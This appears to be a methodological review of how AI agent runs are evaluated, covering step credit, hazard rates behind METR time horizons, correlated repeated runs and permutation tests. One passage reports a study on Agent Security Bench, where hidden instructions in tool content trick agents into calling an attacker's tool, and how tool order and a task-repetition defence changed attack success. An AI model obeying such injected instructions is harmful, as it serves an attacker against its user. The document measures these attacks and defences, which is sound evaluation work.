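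The replayed contrasts were themselves a poor standard at this sample size. They were nonzero on 540 of the 1,768 turns (30.5%), but randomly reassigning the same results between the original action and its alternatives would produce about 537 nonzero contrasts. The 30.5% therefore mostly reflects how many continuations happened to succeed and gives almost no information about how many steps affected success.

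Zhang therefore repeated the replays on 172 turns with two independent sets of 16 continuations for every action, or 27,520 continuations in total. The sizes of the contrasts agreed fairly well between the two sets (a linear correlation of 0.736), but their order agreed much less (a rank correlation of 0.330). A few large contrasts can produce the higher linear correlation even when noise scrambles the order of many small ones. Agreement was better within individual runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.600, though Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of 43 runs. The credit signals' low scores are therefore partly due to noise in the replays, and they do not show that the signals are useless for training.

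Zhang also tested whether the second signal helped find the right step, apart from the benefit of choosing a better action. For 30 failed runs, Zhang took the turn with the least credit under that signal, chose the best alternative action there using one set of replays, and measured its success in the other set. The alternative succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for repeating the original action. Alternatives chosen the same way at a random turn succeeded 6.9% of the time. The 3.3-point advantage over a random turn had an interval of −2.1 to 13.3 points, so the signal may not have helped find the right step.

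### Predicting failure without explaining it

Some decisions require only a forecast. Gill and colleagues trained a model, Precog-RM, to predict how an unfinished run will end by comparing it with a few labelled successes and failures on the same task. It learns from many tasks which similarities between runs go with similar outcomes, so it can assess runs on a new task without further training.

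They used it to save computation while training a customer-service agent by trial and error. When they could forecast success or failure with enough confidence, they stopped the run and used the predicted outcome as its reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3%, while the agent's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of the rate from ordinary training.

The model can make this saving without identifying what caused a failure. Repeated error messages might be only a symptom of an earlier mistake, but they can still be a good sign that the run will fail. The forecasts must be accurate, because a wrong forecast of failure ends the run early and gives the agent the wrong reward.

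Restarting can also be the better choice when no step was a mistake. In the coin-flip example, the chance of success after two tails is 12.5%, compared with 50% for a new run, so it is better to restart if another five flips are available.

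## Do runs that last longer become more reliable?

A developer deciding whether to restart a run may want to know whether its length so far is a good sign. Suppose an agent's failures cluster near the start, so a run that has completed ten steps is less likely to fail at its next step than a new run is at its first. The agent may have become more reliable as it worked, for instance because it now understands the task. Or the runs that were likely to fail may have failed already.

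The *hazard* at a step is the chance that a run fails there if it has not failed earlier. Selection alone can make the hazard fall in later steps. In a constructed example, an agent starts 1,000 runs on hard tasks and 1,000 on easy tasks. The hazard at every step is 50% on the hard tasks and 10% on the easy ones.

| Step | Hard-task runs still going | Easy-task runs still going | Failures at this step | Hazard across all runs |
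|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 340 | 24% |
| 3 | 250 | 810 | 206 | 19% |

The average hazard falls even though no run becomes safer by lasting longer. Hard tasks account for half the runs at step 1 but only 24% at step 3, and as they drop out the average approaches 10%. Someone who doesn't know which task a run belongs to can still use its survival to forecast its chances, because a run that has lasted three steps is probably on an easy task.

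Most tasks don't reveal when a run failed, so researchers can rarely measure the hazard step by step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used a task that does. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait for a larger reward or claim a small one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. Agents claimed immediately in 6.2% of runs, but at later steps the hazard averaged less than 1%. However, the 84,540 runs came from eight model families under 64 sets of conditions, and some families were much more prone to early claims than others. At least part of the drop therefore occurred because runs from the more prone families were more likely to have ended already.

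### The half-life proposal

Most of the debate about agents' hazards relies on less direct evidence, namely the curve behind METR's time horizons, on which success rates fall as tasks take human experts longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, read this declining curve as a survival curve. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is:

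```
S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)
```

The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, and that agents fail because they must complete every one and seldom recover from a mistake.

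A reply, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, explains the same data without any accumulation of risk. A longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and the agent succeeds if its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest one. If the model draws m random numbers and the task draws n, and the higher maximum wins, the model wins with probability m/(m + n). When n is proportional to the task's length, this becomes:

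```
S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)
```

This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. The slopes fitted to METR's data for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Ord answered that he saw the constant hazard as a null hypothesis and expected better models to outperform it eventually.

### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use for risks that change over time:

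```
S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)
```

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. He took the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, though he warned that the data were limited. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard, persuaded by the consistency of Hamilton's result.

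The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve were each the better fit for seven models. METR compared a wider set of curves in March 2026 and found that several predicted held-out tasks about equally well. The choice of curve still matters for estimating very reliable performance. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is about a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

A more basic problem with both men's conclusion is that the curve averages over many tasks, and Hamilton acknowledged that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, the overall hazard would appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

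### Why a better curve would not settle it

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned that footnote into a proof. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty multiplier, Z, and the agent's chance of completing it is:

```
p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)
```

The shape k describes how the hazard changes within a task, while κ describes the curve obtained by averaging p over tasks of each length. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k ≥ κ, given a suitable spread of Z. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.6), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard, a Weibull fit to the results gave a κ of 0.53.

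The same holds for METR's logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where k can be any value from β upwards. To check the case β = 1, suppose every task has a constant hazard λ per minute, and λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging exp(−λt) over that distribution gives 1/(1 + t/h), which is also the curve that the hardest-subtask model predicts. Two quite different explanations of why agents fail therefore give the same success rate at every length.

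k cannot be below β or κ, so a curve of either form can rule out some falling hazards, and a slope above 1 would also rule out a constant hazard. Neither form can rule out a rising hazard, however precisely the curve is measured.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent:

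```
p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)
```

Succeeding twice on a task of length t is therefore as hard as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, the equivalent single task is twice as long. It is shorter than that if the hazard rises within a task, because the accumulated risk doubles before the length does, and longer if the hazard falls.

In the example below, all three rows have the same single-run curve, which is logistic with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour.

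| Hazard within each task | Both of two runs succeed on a one-hour task | Length at which a single run succeeds as often |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 33% | 143 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 36% | 120 minutes |
| Rises (k = 2) | 43% | 85 minutes |

A rising hazard makes the chance of success on each task drop steeply with length, so the average success rate can decline gently only if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. When they do, repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if task length alone determined an agent's chance of success and its runs were independent.

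Zhao's estimator first fits a logistic curve to the tasks' success rates against task length, measured in doublings. For each task, it then calculates the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. A task with six successes in eight runs, for example, has a share of (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or 54%. The estimator fits a second curve with the same slope to these shares, and the horizontal distance between the two curves, in doublings, estimates 1/k. An estimate of 1 means the hazard is constant, one below 1 means it rises, and one above 1 means it falls.

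The test of whether the hazard rises or falls does not require the Weibull formula. If the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the distance is at least one doubling. So an interval for the distance that lies entirely below 1 is evidence against both a constant hazard and one that falls throughout, although the hazard might still fall during part of a run.

Zhao stresses that the data cannot verify several other assumptions. Runs must be independent given the task, since a shared cause such as a server fault would also make them agree. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the single-run curve must be logistic. Interpreting k as something that happens during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot test this because they never include the same task at two lengths.

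### Zhao's results

Zhao applied the estimator to two public releases of METR's runs. The older release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not an independent replication. Excluding models with too few repeated tasks left 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer.

In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. The intervals are wide, however, so some hazards could still fall. The evidence for rising hazards comes from the strongest models, which had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fit. Their estimates of 1/k ranged from 0.24 to 0.45 in the older release and from 0.36 to 0.74 in the newer one. The next table shows how many had intervals entirely below 1.

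| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from batches started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

The result is fairly robust in the older release but depends on the source of the task lengths in the newer one. Restricting the analysis to one source leaves fewer tasks, which widens the intervals, but the estimates also shift. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median 1/k was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only. Both subsets give a higher median than the full set, so mixing the two kinds of task may itself lower the estimate. The comparison is inexact, however, because the median for estimated times covers 13 models instead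 of 20.

Human completion times are especially likely to be estimates for long tasks. METR reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the newer release have measured human times.

### Errors in length and missing tasks

METR's March 2026 analysis suggests that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. If recorded lengths scatter randomly around the true ones, the fitted curve is too flat. A flatter curve has to move further sideways to fall by the same amount, so 1/k comes out too large. When true lengths and errors both follow normal distributions on the logarithmic scale, Zhao shows that:

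```
observed 1/k = true 1/k × (variance of true lengths + variance of errors) / variance of true lengths
```

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true lengths, a true value of 0.8 appears as 1, and a rising hazard looks constant. Such errors would make Zhao's finding of rising hazards conservative. But if the true lengths scatter around the recorded ones, as might happen when researchers give many tasks the same rounded estimate, the distance does not change.

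Zhao tried a correction that adds artificial noise to the lengths, tracks how the estimate changes and extrapolates back to no noise. The correction lowered the median 1/k for the strongest models from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer one. But adding noise raises the estimate under either kind of error, so that rise cannot show whether the correction was needed.

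Dropping tasks by their results causes a larger distortion. An analyst might discard tasks as uninformative because every other model solves them or none does. Repeated runs tend to agree on such tasks, so removing them lowers the measured agreement and makes hazards appear to fall. In Zhao's simulations, this filter raised 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, while the error without it was at most about 0.02. Keeping only tasks with mixed outcomes would be worse still, because with two runs per task it would leave no double successes.

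### What a rising hazard would mean

Even if the statistical assumptions hold, a k above 1 does not show that agents become less reliable as they work. It could mean that mistakes compound and raise the hazard during a run. But it could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it, which would make longer tasks harder from the first step.

The size of the estimates makes the first explanation hard to accept on its own. For GPT-5 in the older release, 1/k is 0.27, so k is about 3.7 and doubling a task's length multiplies the accumulated risk by 13. If GPT-5 completed a task 90% of the time, it would complete one twice as long, with the same Z, about 25% of the time. Compounding mistakes could in principle be that severe, but 1/k also approaches 0 whenever an agent always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves others, whatever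 happens during its runs.

Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. They let difficulty vary freely with task length and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steeply. Read as a survival curve, this would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth. It is more plausible that the tasks in this range happen to be about equally hard. The flat stretch also departs from the logistic curve that Zhao's estimator depends on.

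METR explained in January 2026 that a time horizon measures the human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish much faster than people. We therefore can't tell from a hazard per human minute whether an agent's fiftieth step is riskier than its fifth, which makes it harder to decide when to restart a run. Zhao concludes that separating the effect of compounding mistakes from that of harder tasks requires running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

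## What if the repeated runs are not interchangeable?

A shared fault that makes many runs fail together would undermine Zhao's estimator. It can also mislead an evaluator who groups runs by outcome, because the successes and failures may come from runs made under different conditions.

### Exchangeable runs can still be correlated

Formally, if Yi is the record of run i, including its outcome and features, then n runs are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense when the following holds for every reordering σ of the run numbers:

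```
P(Y1 = y1, ..., Yn = yn)  =  P(Yσ(1) = y1, ..., Yσ(n) = yn)
```

If we look only at outcomes and the sequence could continue forever, de Finetti's theorem gives the probability of any particular sequence with k successes in n runs:

```
P(sequence)  =  ∫ p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) dF(p)
```

If runs succeed independently at rate p, the probability of the sequence is p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). F describes how p may vary. Exchangeable runs are therefore independent given p, but p may not be the task's long-run success rate.

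Suppose an evaluator starts 50 runs together, and a coin flip decides whether the tools work for all of them. The runs are exchangeable, because their numbering carries no information, and they are independent once we know whether the tools work. Until we know that, a failure in the first run makes failures in the others more likely, so the runs are not independent given only the task's overall success rate.

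Many analyses need this stronger property. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, for example, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They explicitly assume that each model has a fixed success rate on each problem and that its five runs are independent draws at that rate. Several common features of an evaluation can make this assumption false.

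| Cause | How it affects the runs |
|---|---|
| Shared seed | Several runs use the same random numbers and may be identical |
| Server batching | The server processes requests together, which can change their results, and a busy period affects many runs |
| Provider change | Runs before and after the change come from different systems |
| Cache | A run repeats a stored answer instead of producing a new one |
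| Leftover state | A run starts with files or memory that an earlier run changed |
| Selective retries | The evaluator repeats some runs because of their results |
| Shared tool fault | The same outage or limit affects several runs |

### A batch with faulty tools

In a constructed example, an evaluator runs one task 100 times, in two batches of 50. In the first batch the tools work normally, and the agent succeeds in 80% of runs and retries a command in 10%. In the second batch the tools are faulty, so the agent succeeds in 20% of runs and retries a command in 90%. Retrying has no effect on success in either batch.

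| | Success rate with a retry | Success rate without a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Normal batch | 4 of 5 (80%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Faulty batch | 9 of 45 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Both batches pooled | 13 of 50 (26%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |

An evaluator who grouped the 100 runs by outcome would find retries in 26% of the successes and 74% of the failures. Telling the agent to stop retrying would not change the success rate, because the state of the tools is a confounder, as the task was when evaluators pooled easy and hard tasks. The remedy is again to compare runs within each group, and within each batch, successes and failures contain retries equally often.

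This problem would remain even if the runs were exchangeable, as it did in the testing example. If each run had its own 50% chance of faulty tools, the pooled figures would still average 26% and 74%. With no batches to compare, the evaluator would need a record of the faults in each run.

### What correlated runs are worth

Correlation between runs also makes a success rate less precise than the number of runs suggests. The variance of the number of successes, S, is the sum of n variances, one for each run, and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of runs. If every run has success rate p and every pair has correlation r, then:

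```
Var(S)  =  n × p(1−p)  +  n(n−1) × r × p(1−p)
        =  n × p(1−p) × [1 + (n−1)r]
```

If each future batch in the example is equally likely to be normal or faulty, p is 50%. Two runs from the same batch both succeed with probability (0.8² + 0.2²)/2, or 34%, compared with 25% if they were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.09, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives r = 0.36. The number of successes in a batch of 50 has a standard deviation of 15.3, compared with 3.5 if the runs were independent.

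Dividing n by the factor in square brackets gives the number of independent runs that would estimate p equally well. A batch of 50 is equivalent to only 2.7 independent runs, and even an endless batch would be equivalent to no more than 1/r, or 2.8. With 100 runs, the evaluator would learn much more by using more, smaller batches. Two batches of 50 are equivalent to about 5 independent runs in total, while ten batches of 10 are equivalent to about 24.

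The correlation between runs depends on whether the analyst holds the problem fixed. When Zhou and colleagues pooled runs from all their problems, the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, because some problems are much harder than others. Given a problem's own success rate, its runs could still be independent. An interval that treated all of a model's runs as independent was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as it should be for estimating the average success rate on the 99 problems in the study.

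### Shared seeds and shared prompts

Repeating a task with the same seed may add no information. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested seven agents on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, which measures how often hidden instructions trick an agent into using an attacker's tool. Their server handled one request at a time at temperature 0. When they repeated a pass through all 400 cases with the same settings, every result was the same.

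They then changed only Python's hash seed, a number that affects the order in which Python lists the items in a set. This changed up to 17% of an agent's results. The benchmark stores tool names in a set, so the seed determines how early the attacker's tool appears in the agent's list. In 5,439 comparisons, two seeds happened to produce the same tool order for a case, and the results never differed. All 1,313 differences occurred in the other 15,331 comparisons, which is strong evidence that the seed affected the results through the order of the tools.

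A seed can also link the results of different tasks. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer every question in a benchmark many times. Ali checked whether the answers to some questions tended to be right on the same passes and wrong on the same passes. A model's knowledge is the same on every pass, so it can't produce this pattern within one model.

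In 12 experiments, every answer had its own seed, and Ali detected no such pattern. The pattern was clear in three others, where the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a set of example questions in the prompt. With a shared seed, a random draw that favours the letter B at one step favours it in every question that the model answers at that step. In the experiment with a shared seed, the letter of the correct answer accounted for 73% of the variation in how strongly questions belonged to the main pattern.

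These correlations are between different questions on the same pass. Repeated answers to one question can still be independent if each pass has a new seed, so sharing a seed across the questions in a pass does not necessarily bias a comparison within one task. But an analyst who treats those questions as independent may misjudge how much the overall score will vary.

### Servers and providers

Server batching can change results even when the seed stays the same. When Bounite and Iklassov let the server batch requests, repeating a pass with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the results for four agents.

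Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent 100 requests to a commercial service, each asking a model to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem. They sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. Only 78 copies returned the same full ranking. Most of the changes were small, and the top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases.

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight, so they sent the same 100 requests in five sessions on each of two days. The typical pair of sessions agreed on 80.5% of rankings when both were on the same day and 80.0% when they were on different days. Rankings varied about as much within a day as between days, so an overnight change was not needed to explain the first result. Zhu and Zhang also found similar instability at three other providers.

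Repeated runs that vary at random are still interchangeable if each run draws its own noise independently. They stop being interchangeable when a shared condition changes the behaviour of many runs at once, and server load appears to be such a condition. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to make results independent of batching. Repeated requests returned different rankings 1.3% of the time on a quiet server and 10.8% of the time when eight other streams of requests were running. They tested one model on one server, and measured whether rankings agreed, not whether they were correct. Heavy load may therefore make results less stable without lowering the success rate.

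Provider metadata is a poor guide to whether runs are interchangeable. Some providers return a *system fingerprint*, a code meant to identify the configuration that handled a request, but it does not reliably show whether the model's behaviour has changed. One OpenAI model returned 19 fingerprints in one day of testing, but rankings with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85%) than rankings with different ones (88%). A DeepSeek model returned the same fingerprint throughout, and its rankings still agreed only 88% of the time.

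Even two copies of a server with the same settings can give different results. In one of Bounite and Iklassov's tests, two such copies differed on 116 of 397 cases with the same seed. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the copies selected different low-level routines for the same calculations, but they did not test this. An evaluator who made half the runs on each copy would have two batches without knowing it.

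### Leftover state and selective retries

An evaluator's software can also make one run affect another. If an agent fixes a file and the next run starts in the same folder, the second agent may succeed because the fix is already there. Zhu and Zhang had a related accident when two copies of their program wrote to the same folder at once. The data for one session contained 285 requests instead of 100, with conflicting results for 21 of the original requests. They set aside that day's data and repeated the session later.

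Selective retries change what the recorded runs represent. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and the evaluator repeats each failed run once and keeps only the second result. The recorded success rate will be 75%. All the recorded failures will be second attempts, while two thirds of the successes will be first attempts, so anything that changed between attempts will differ between the outcome groups. For the same reason, Zhu and Zhang prohibit repeating requests until the results agree, or dropping results that disagree. An evaluator can still use several attempts if they fix the number in advance and keep every result.

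### Luck in the tools

Some runs fail because of bad luck with their tools. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much this matters for a small agent that handles customer requests in a simulated office. Each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary failure, a lasting outage or out-of-date data. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight *fault schedules*, which specify when faults occur, and ran the agent eight times under each. The *luck share* is the part of the variation in reward that comes from differences between schedules:

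```
luck share  =  variance between schedules / (variance between schedules + variance within schedules)
```

The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after 100 training steps. The variation within schedules includes randomness in the agent's choices as well as differences in how it handles the same fault, so it is not all skill. Sakib chose the mix of faults so that luck would matter appreciably, so the result shows that luck can be a large source of variation, but not how large it is in ordinary evaluations.

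The luck share is also the correlation r between two runs with the same fault schedule. At a luck share of 0.35, eight runs that share a schedule estimate the average reward only as precisely as 2.3 independent runs would.

Sharing faults also affects which tasks have mixed outcomes. In Sakib's training experiments, 52% to 54% of groups of eight runs had identical rewards when the runs shared a fault schedule, compared with about 13% when each run had its own. Separate schedules therefore give an evaluator many more groups with both successes and failures to compare. But some of these groups are mixed only because some runs were luckier, so the comparison may reflect the faults more than the agent's choices.

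The type of fault also determines whether a retry can help. In Sakib's simulation, a retry after a temporary failure has a fresh chance of working, while a retry during an outage always fails. Retries might therefore rescue some runs and still be more common in failed runs, because runs with more faults give the agent more reasons to retry. Recording only that a tool returned an error would not distinguish temporary failures from outages.

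### Tests and what they miss

If runs of a task are exchangeable, every ordering of their results is equally likely. An analyst can therefore shuffle the results within each task many times and check whether the real order looks unusual by comparison. In the example with faulty tools, the success rate falls from 80% in the first 50 runs to 20% in the last 50. Shuffling these results would typically produce a gap of around 10 points, so the 60-point gap would be clear evidence against exchangeability.

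Another test checks how often neighbouring runs have the same outcome. In the same example, about two thirds of neighbouring pairs do, compared with about half of all pairs. This test can detect conditions that come and go, even if the first and second halves have the same success rate.

Zhou and colleagues applied both ideas to the five runs of each problem. They compared success rates across run labels 1 to 5 using Cochran's Q, a test for repeated yes-or-no results. The largest difference between labels was 0.8 percentage points with one prompt and 1.4 with another, and neither was statistically significant. On problems with mixed outcomes, runs with neighbouring labels agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%. Positive dependence between neighbours would have made them agree more often than other pairs.

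Zhou and colleagues explain that these results provide only limited reassurance. They submitted the five requests for a problem in one job, and the provider could process them in any order. The label on a request therefore did not indicate when the model answered it, so the tests could not detect gradual change over the hours a job took.

Neither test can detect a condition that affects every run equally. If all 100 runs in the example had faulty tools, the order of their outcomes would still look random. A cache that always returned the same answer would make every run of a problem agree, leaving no differences to test. Runs also agree when the model always solves or never solves a problem. About 80% of Zhou and colleagues' problems had five identical outcomes for a typical model, so agreement alone could not show whether a cache was responsible.

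When the suspected cause affects whole batches, the analyst should shuffle the batch labels instead of the individual runs. Zhu and Zhang did this with their ten sessions. Of the 252 ways to divide ten sessions into two groups of five, 98% produced a difference at least as large as the observed difference between days. This supports their conclusion that the two days were alike, though a small change would be easy to miss with only ten sessions.

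A further test looks for *overdispersion*, meaning that results vary more between batches or passes than independent runs would. Suppose each pass covers m tasks, and two passes disagree on an average share D of them. Two independent runs of a task with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the tasks also vary independently of one another, the variance of a pass's overall success rate is therefore:

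```
Var(success rate)  =  Σ p(1−p) / m²  =  D / (2m)
```

With 400 tasks and 13.6% disagreement, for example, the standard deviation should be 1.3 percentage points. Bounite and Iklassov used this formula to check whether using one hash seed for a whole pass made the results of different cases correlated. The variance between passes was 1.7 times the prediction, which suggests that it did. When every case had its own random tool order, the variance was 0.9 times the prediction.

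This test needs several batches or passes, and it can miss effects that cancel out. When Bounite and Iklassov compared two hash seeds for one agent, 7.0% of the results changed but the overall attack success rate was 8.2% with both. A shared seed that favours the letter B can similarly raise success on questions whose answer is B and lower it on others.

Ali's test can find some of these patterns because it compares individual questions. It first calculates how strongly each pair of questions is correlated across passes, then finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A large eigenvalue indicates that many questions vary together, in the same or opposite directions. For large samples of independent answers, the largest eigenvalue should be close to:

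```
(1 + √(number of questions / number of passes))²
```

For 173 questions and 100 passes, this is 5.36. In simulations of that size, the test always detected a weak influence shared by all the questions. With only 43 questions, it detected the same influence 47% of the time and usually missed even a stronger influence confined to nine questions. Finding no pattern is therefore weak evidence that small groups of tasks are independent.

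### Collecting runs that are easier to compare

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by *interleaving* conditions, or mixing their runs over time. Suppose an evaluator tests an old prompt in the normal batch and a new one in the faulty batch. Even if the prompts work equally well, the old one will appear to succeed 80% of the time and the new one 20%. Running each prompt 25 times in each batch would give both an expected success rate of 50%. A random order within each batch is safer than strict alternation, because a provider might also alternate between two servers.

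Interleaving protects comparisons between conditions that the evaluator assigns, such as prompts, but not between actions that the agent chooses, such as retrying a command, because the agent may choose them in response to a fault.

With timestamps, an analyst can test for changes over time. Zhou and colleagues recommend timestamping requests or deliberately interleaving them, though they had done neither. The log should include each request's start and finish times, the server, the model version that the provider returned and any retries. Without these details, an analyst may be unable to tell which runs belong to the same batch.

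Each run should also start in a fresh environment, with new copies of its files and databases, no memory from earlier runs and its own folder for results. This prevents one run from changing the next, but it can't control outside services that several runs share.

In a simulation, the evaluator can also control tool faults. Sakib's software determines each fault from a recorded schedule and a description of the event. The description includes the tool, the resource it uses and how many times that event has occurred. Two runs with the same schedule therefore face the same fault when they make the same call, even if their earlier calls differed. The consequences can still differ, because an earlier action may have changed the data or used up a rate limit.

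Sharing a schedule between two conditions makes their comparison more precise because neither can benefit from easier faults. In Sakib's analysis, the variance of the difference between two such runs falls by the luck share, so a luck share of 0.35 reduces it by 35%. The evaluator should still draw a new schedule for each pair of runs, since a result from one schedule may depend on its particular faults.

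The same approach works for other accidental details, such as the order of tools. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. For one agent, it reduced the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one hash seed and 1.8 points with another. They then drew eight new sets of random tool orders and used each set with and without the defence. The attack success rate was lower with the defence in all eight comparisons, by 4.8 points on average.

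Listing the tools in one fixed order would have made the runs easier to repeat, but the result would have depended on which order was used. Without the defence, attacks on this agent succeeded 48.2% of the time when the tools were in alphabetical order and 29.5% when they were in reverse order. The average over 12 sets of random orders was 38.1%.

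## What can be checked with the runs already recorded?

Evaluators often have to work with runs somebody else collected, when it is too late to interleave conditions or fix a shared fault. They can still test whether successes and failures differ by more than chance would produce, and detect some of the ways a real difference can be misleading. They can't determine from these records what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

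### Shuffling outcomes within tasks

Suppose an evaluator finds that runs in which the agent tested its code succeeded more often than other runs of the same tasks. A *permutation test* measures how often a difference that large would appear if the runs' outcomes were unrelated to their features.

1. Carry out the analysis on the recorded outcomes and note the largest within-task difference it finds.
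2. Shuffle the outcomes among the runs of each task. Every run keeps its features, and every task keeps its number of successes.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including any search for features, and note the largest difference again.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Calculate the p-value:

```
p = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)
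```

Shuffling outcomes across tasks would be a mistake, because a difference between easy and hard tasks could then look like a finding about the agent.

A task with k successes in n runs has n!/(k!(n − k)!) possible arrangements of its outcomes. One success in three runs gives only 3, so a single such task cannot produce a p-value below 1/3. Ten such tasks together have 3^10, or 59,049, arrangements. Tasks that the agent always solved or always failed have one arrangement each, so they don't increase the total.

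In a constructed example, an agent succeeds in one of three runs on each of ten tasks. It tests its code in one run per task, and that run is the successful one on seven tasks. The successes could fall among the runs in 59,049 ways, and in 1,161 of these the tested run is the successful one on at least seven tasks, so p is 2.0%.

That figure is correct only if the evaluator looked at no feature other than testing. If the evaluator looks at 20 features that are unrelated to each other, each occurs in one run per task, and none affects success, there is a 33% chance that at least one matches the successes on seven or more tasks. Repeating the search in step 3 corrects for this, because about a third of the shuffled data sets will also contain a feature that matches that well. The correction also works when features overlap, as run length and token use do, because the shuffling keeps each run's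 features together.

The same check works when a language model does the searching. A developer who asks a model why one run succeeded and another failed can swap the two labels and ask again. If the model explains the false labels just as confidently, its explanation of the true ones is weak evidence of why the runs differed. The check requires records that don't reveal the real outcome, because otherwise the model may detect the swap.

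A small p-value is evidence of an association, but not of causation. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the p-value for the association between testing and success would be about 0.001, even though testing had no effect on success. The permutation test assumes that the runs of a task are exchangeable, so if they came in batches under different conditions, the analyst should shuffle only within each batch.

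### Small samples

Many studies have too few runs, or too few repeats of each task, for a within-task test. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied coding agents that acknowledge a problem and then carry on without resolving it. They had a language model read the records of 44 runs and flag those with this pattern. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%).

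Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.003 for this gap. It is a permutation test that shuffles outcomes across all 44 runs, so it can't separate the flag from task difficulty.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers compared the flag with five other features, and multiplying the p-value by six to allow for this still gives only 0.018. But one of those features, a count of words such as "but" and "however", separated the runs slightly better than the flag did. The half of the runs with more of these words failed 90% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest. When each method was used to select 16 runs, the flag picked out 15 failures and the word count 14. A difference of one run is too small to show whether the flag detects the specific pattern or just an agent writing about its difficulties. Among the third of the runs with the least written reasoning, the gap reversed.

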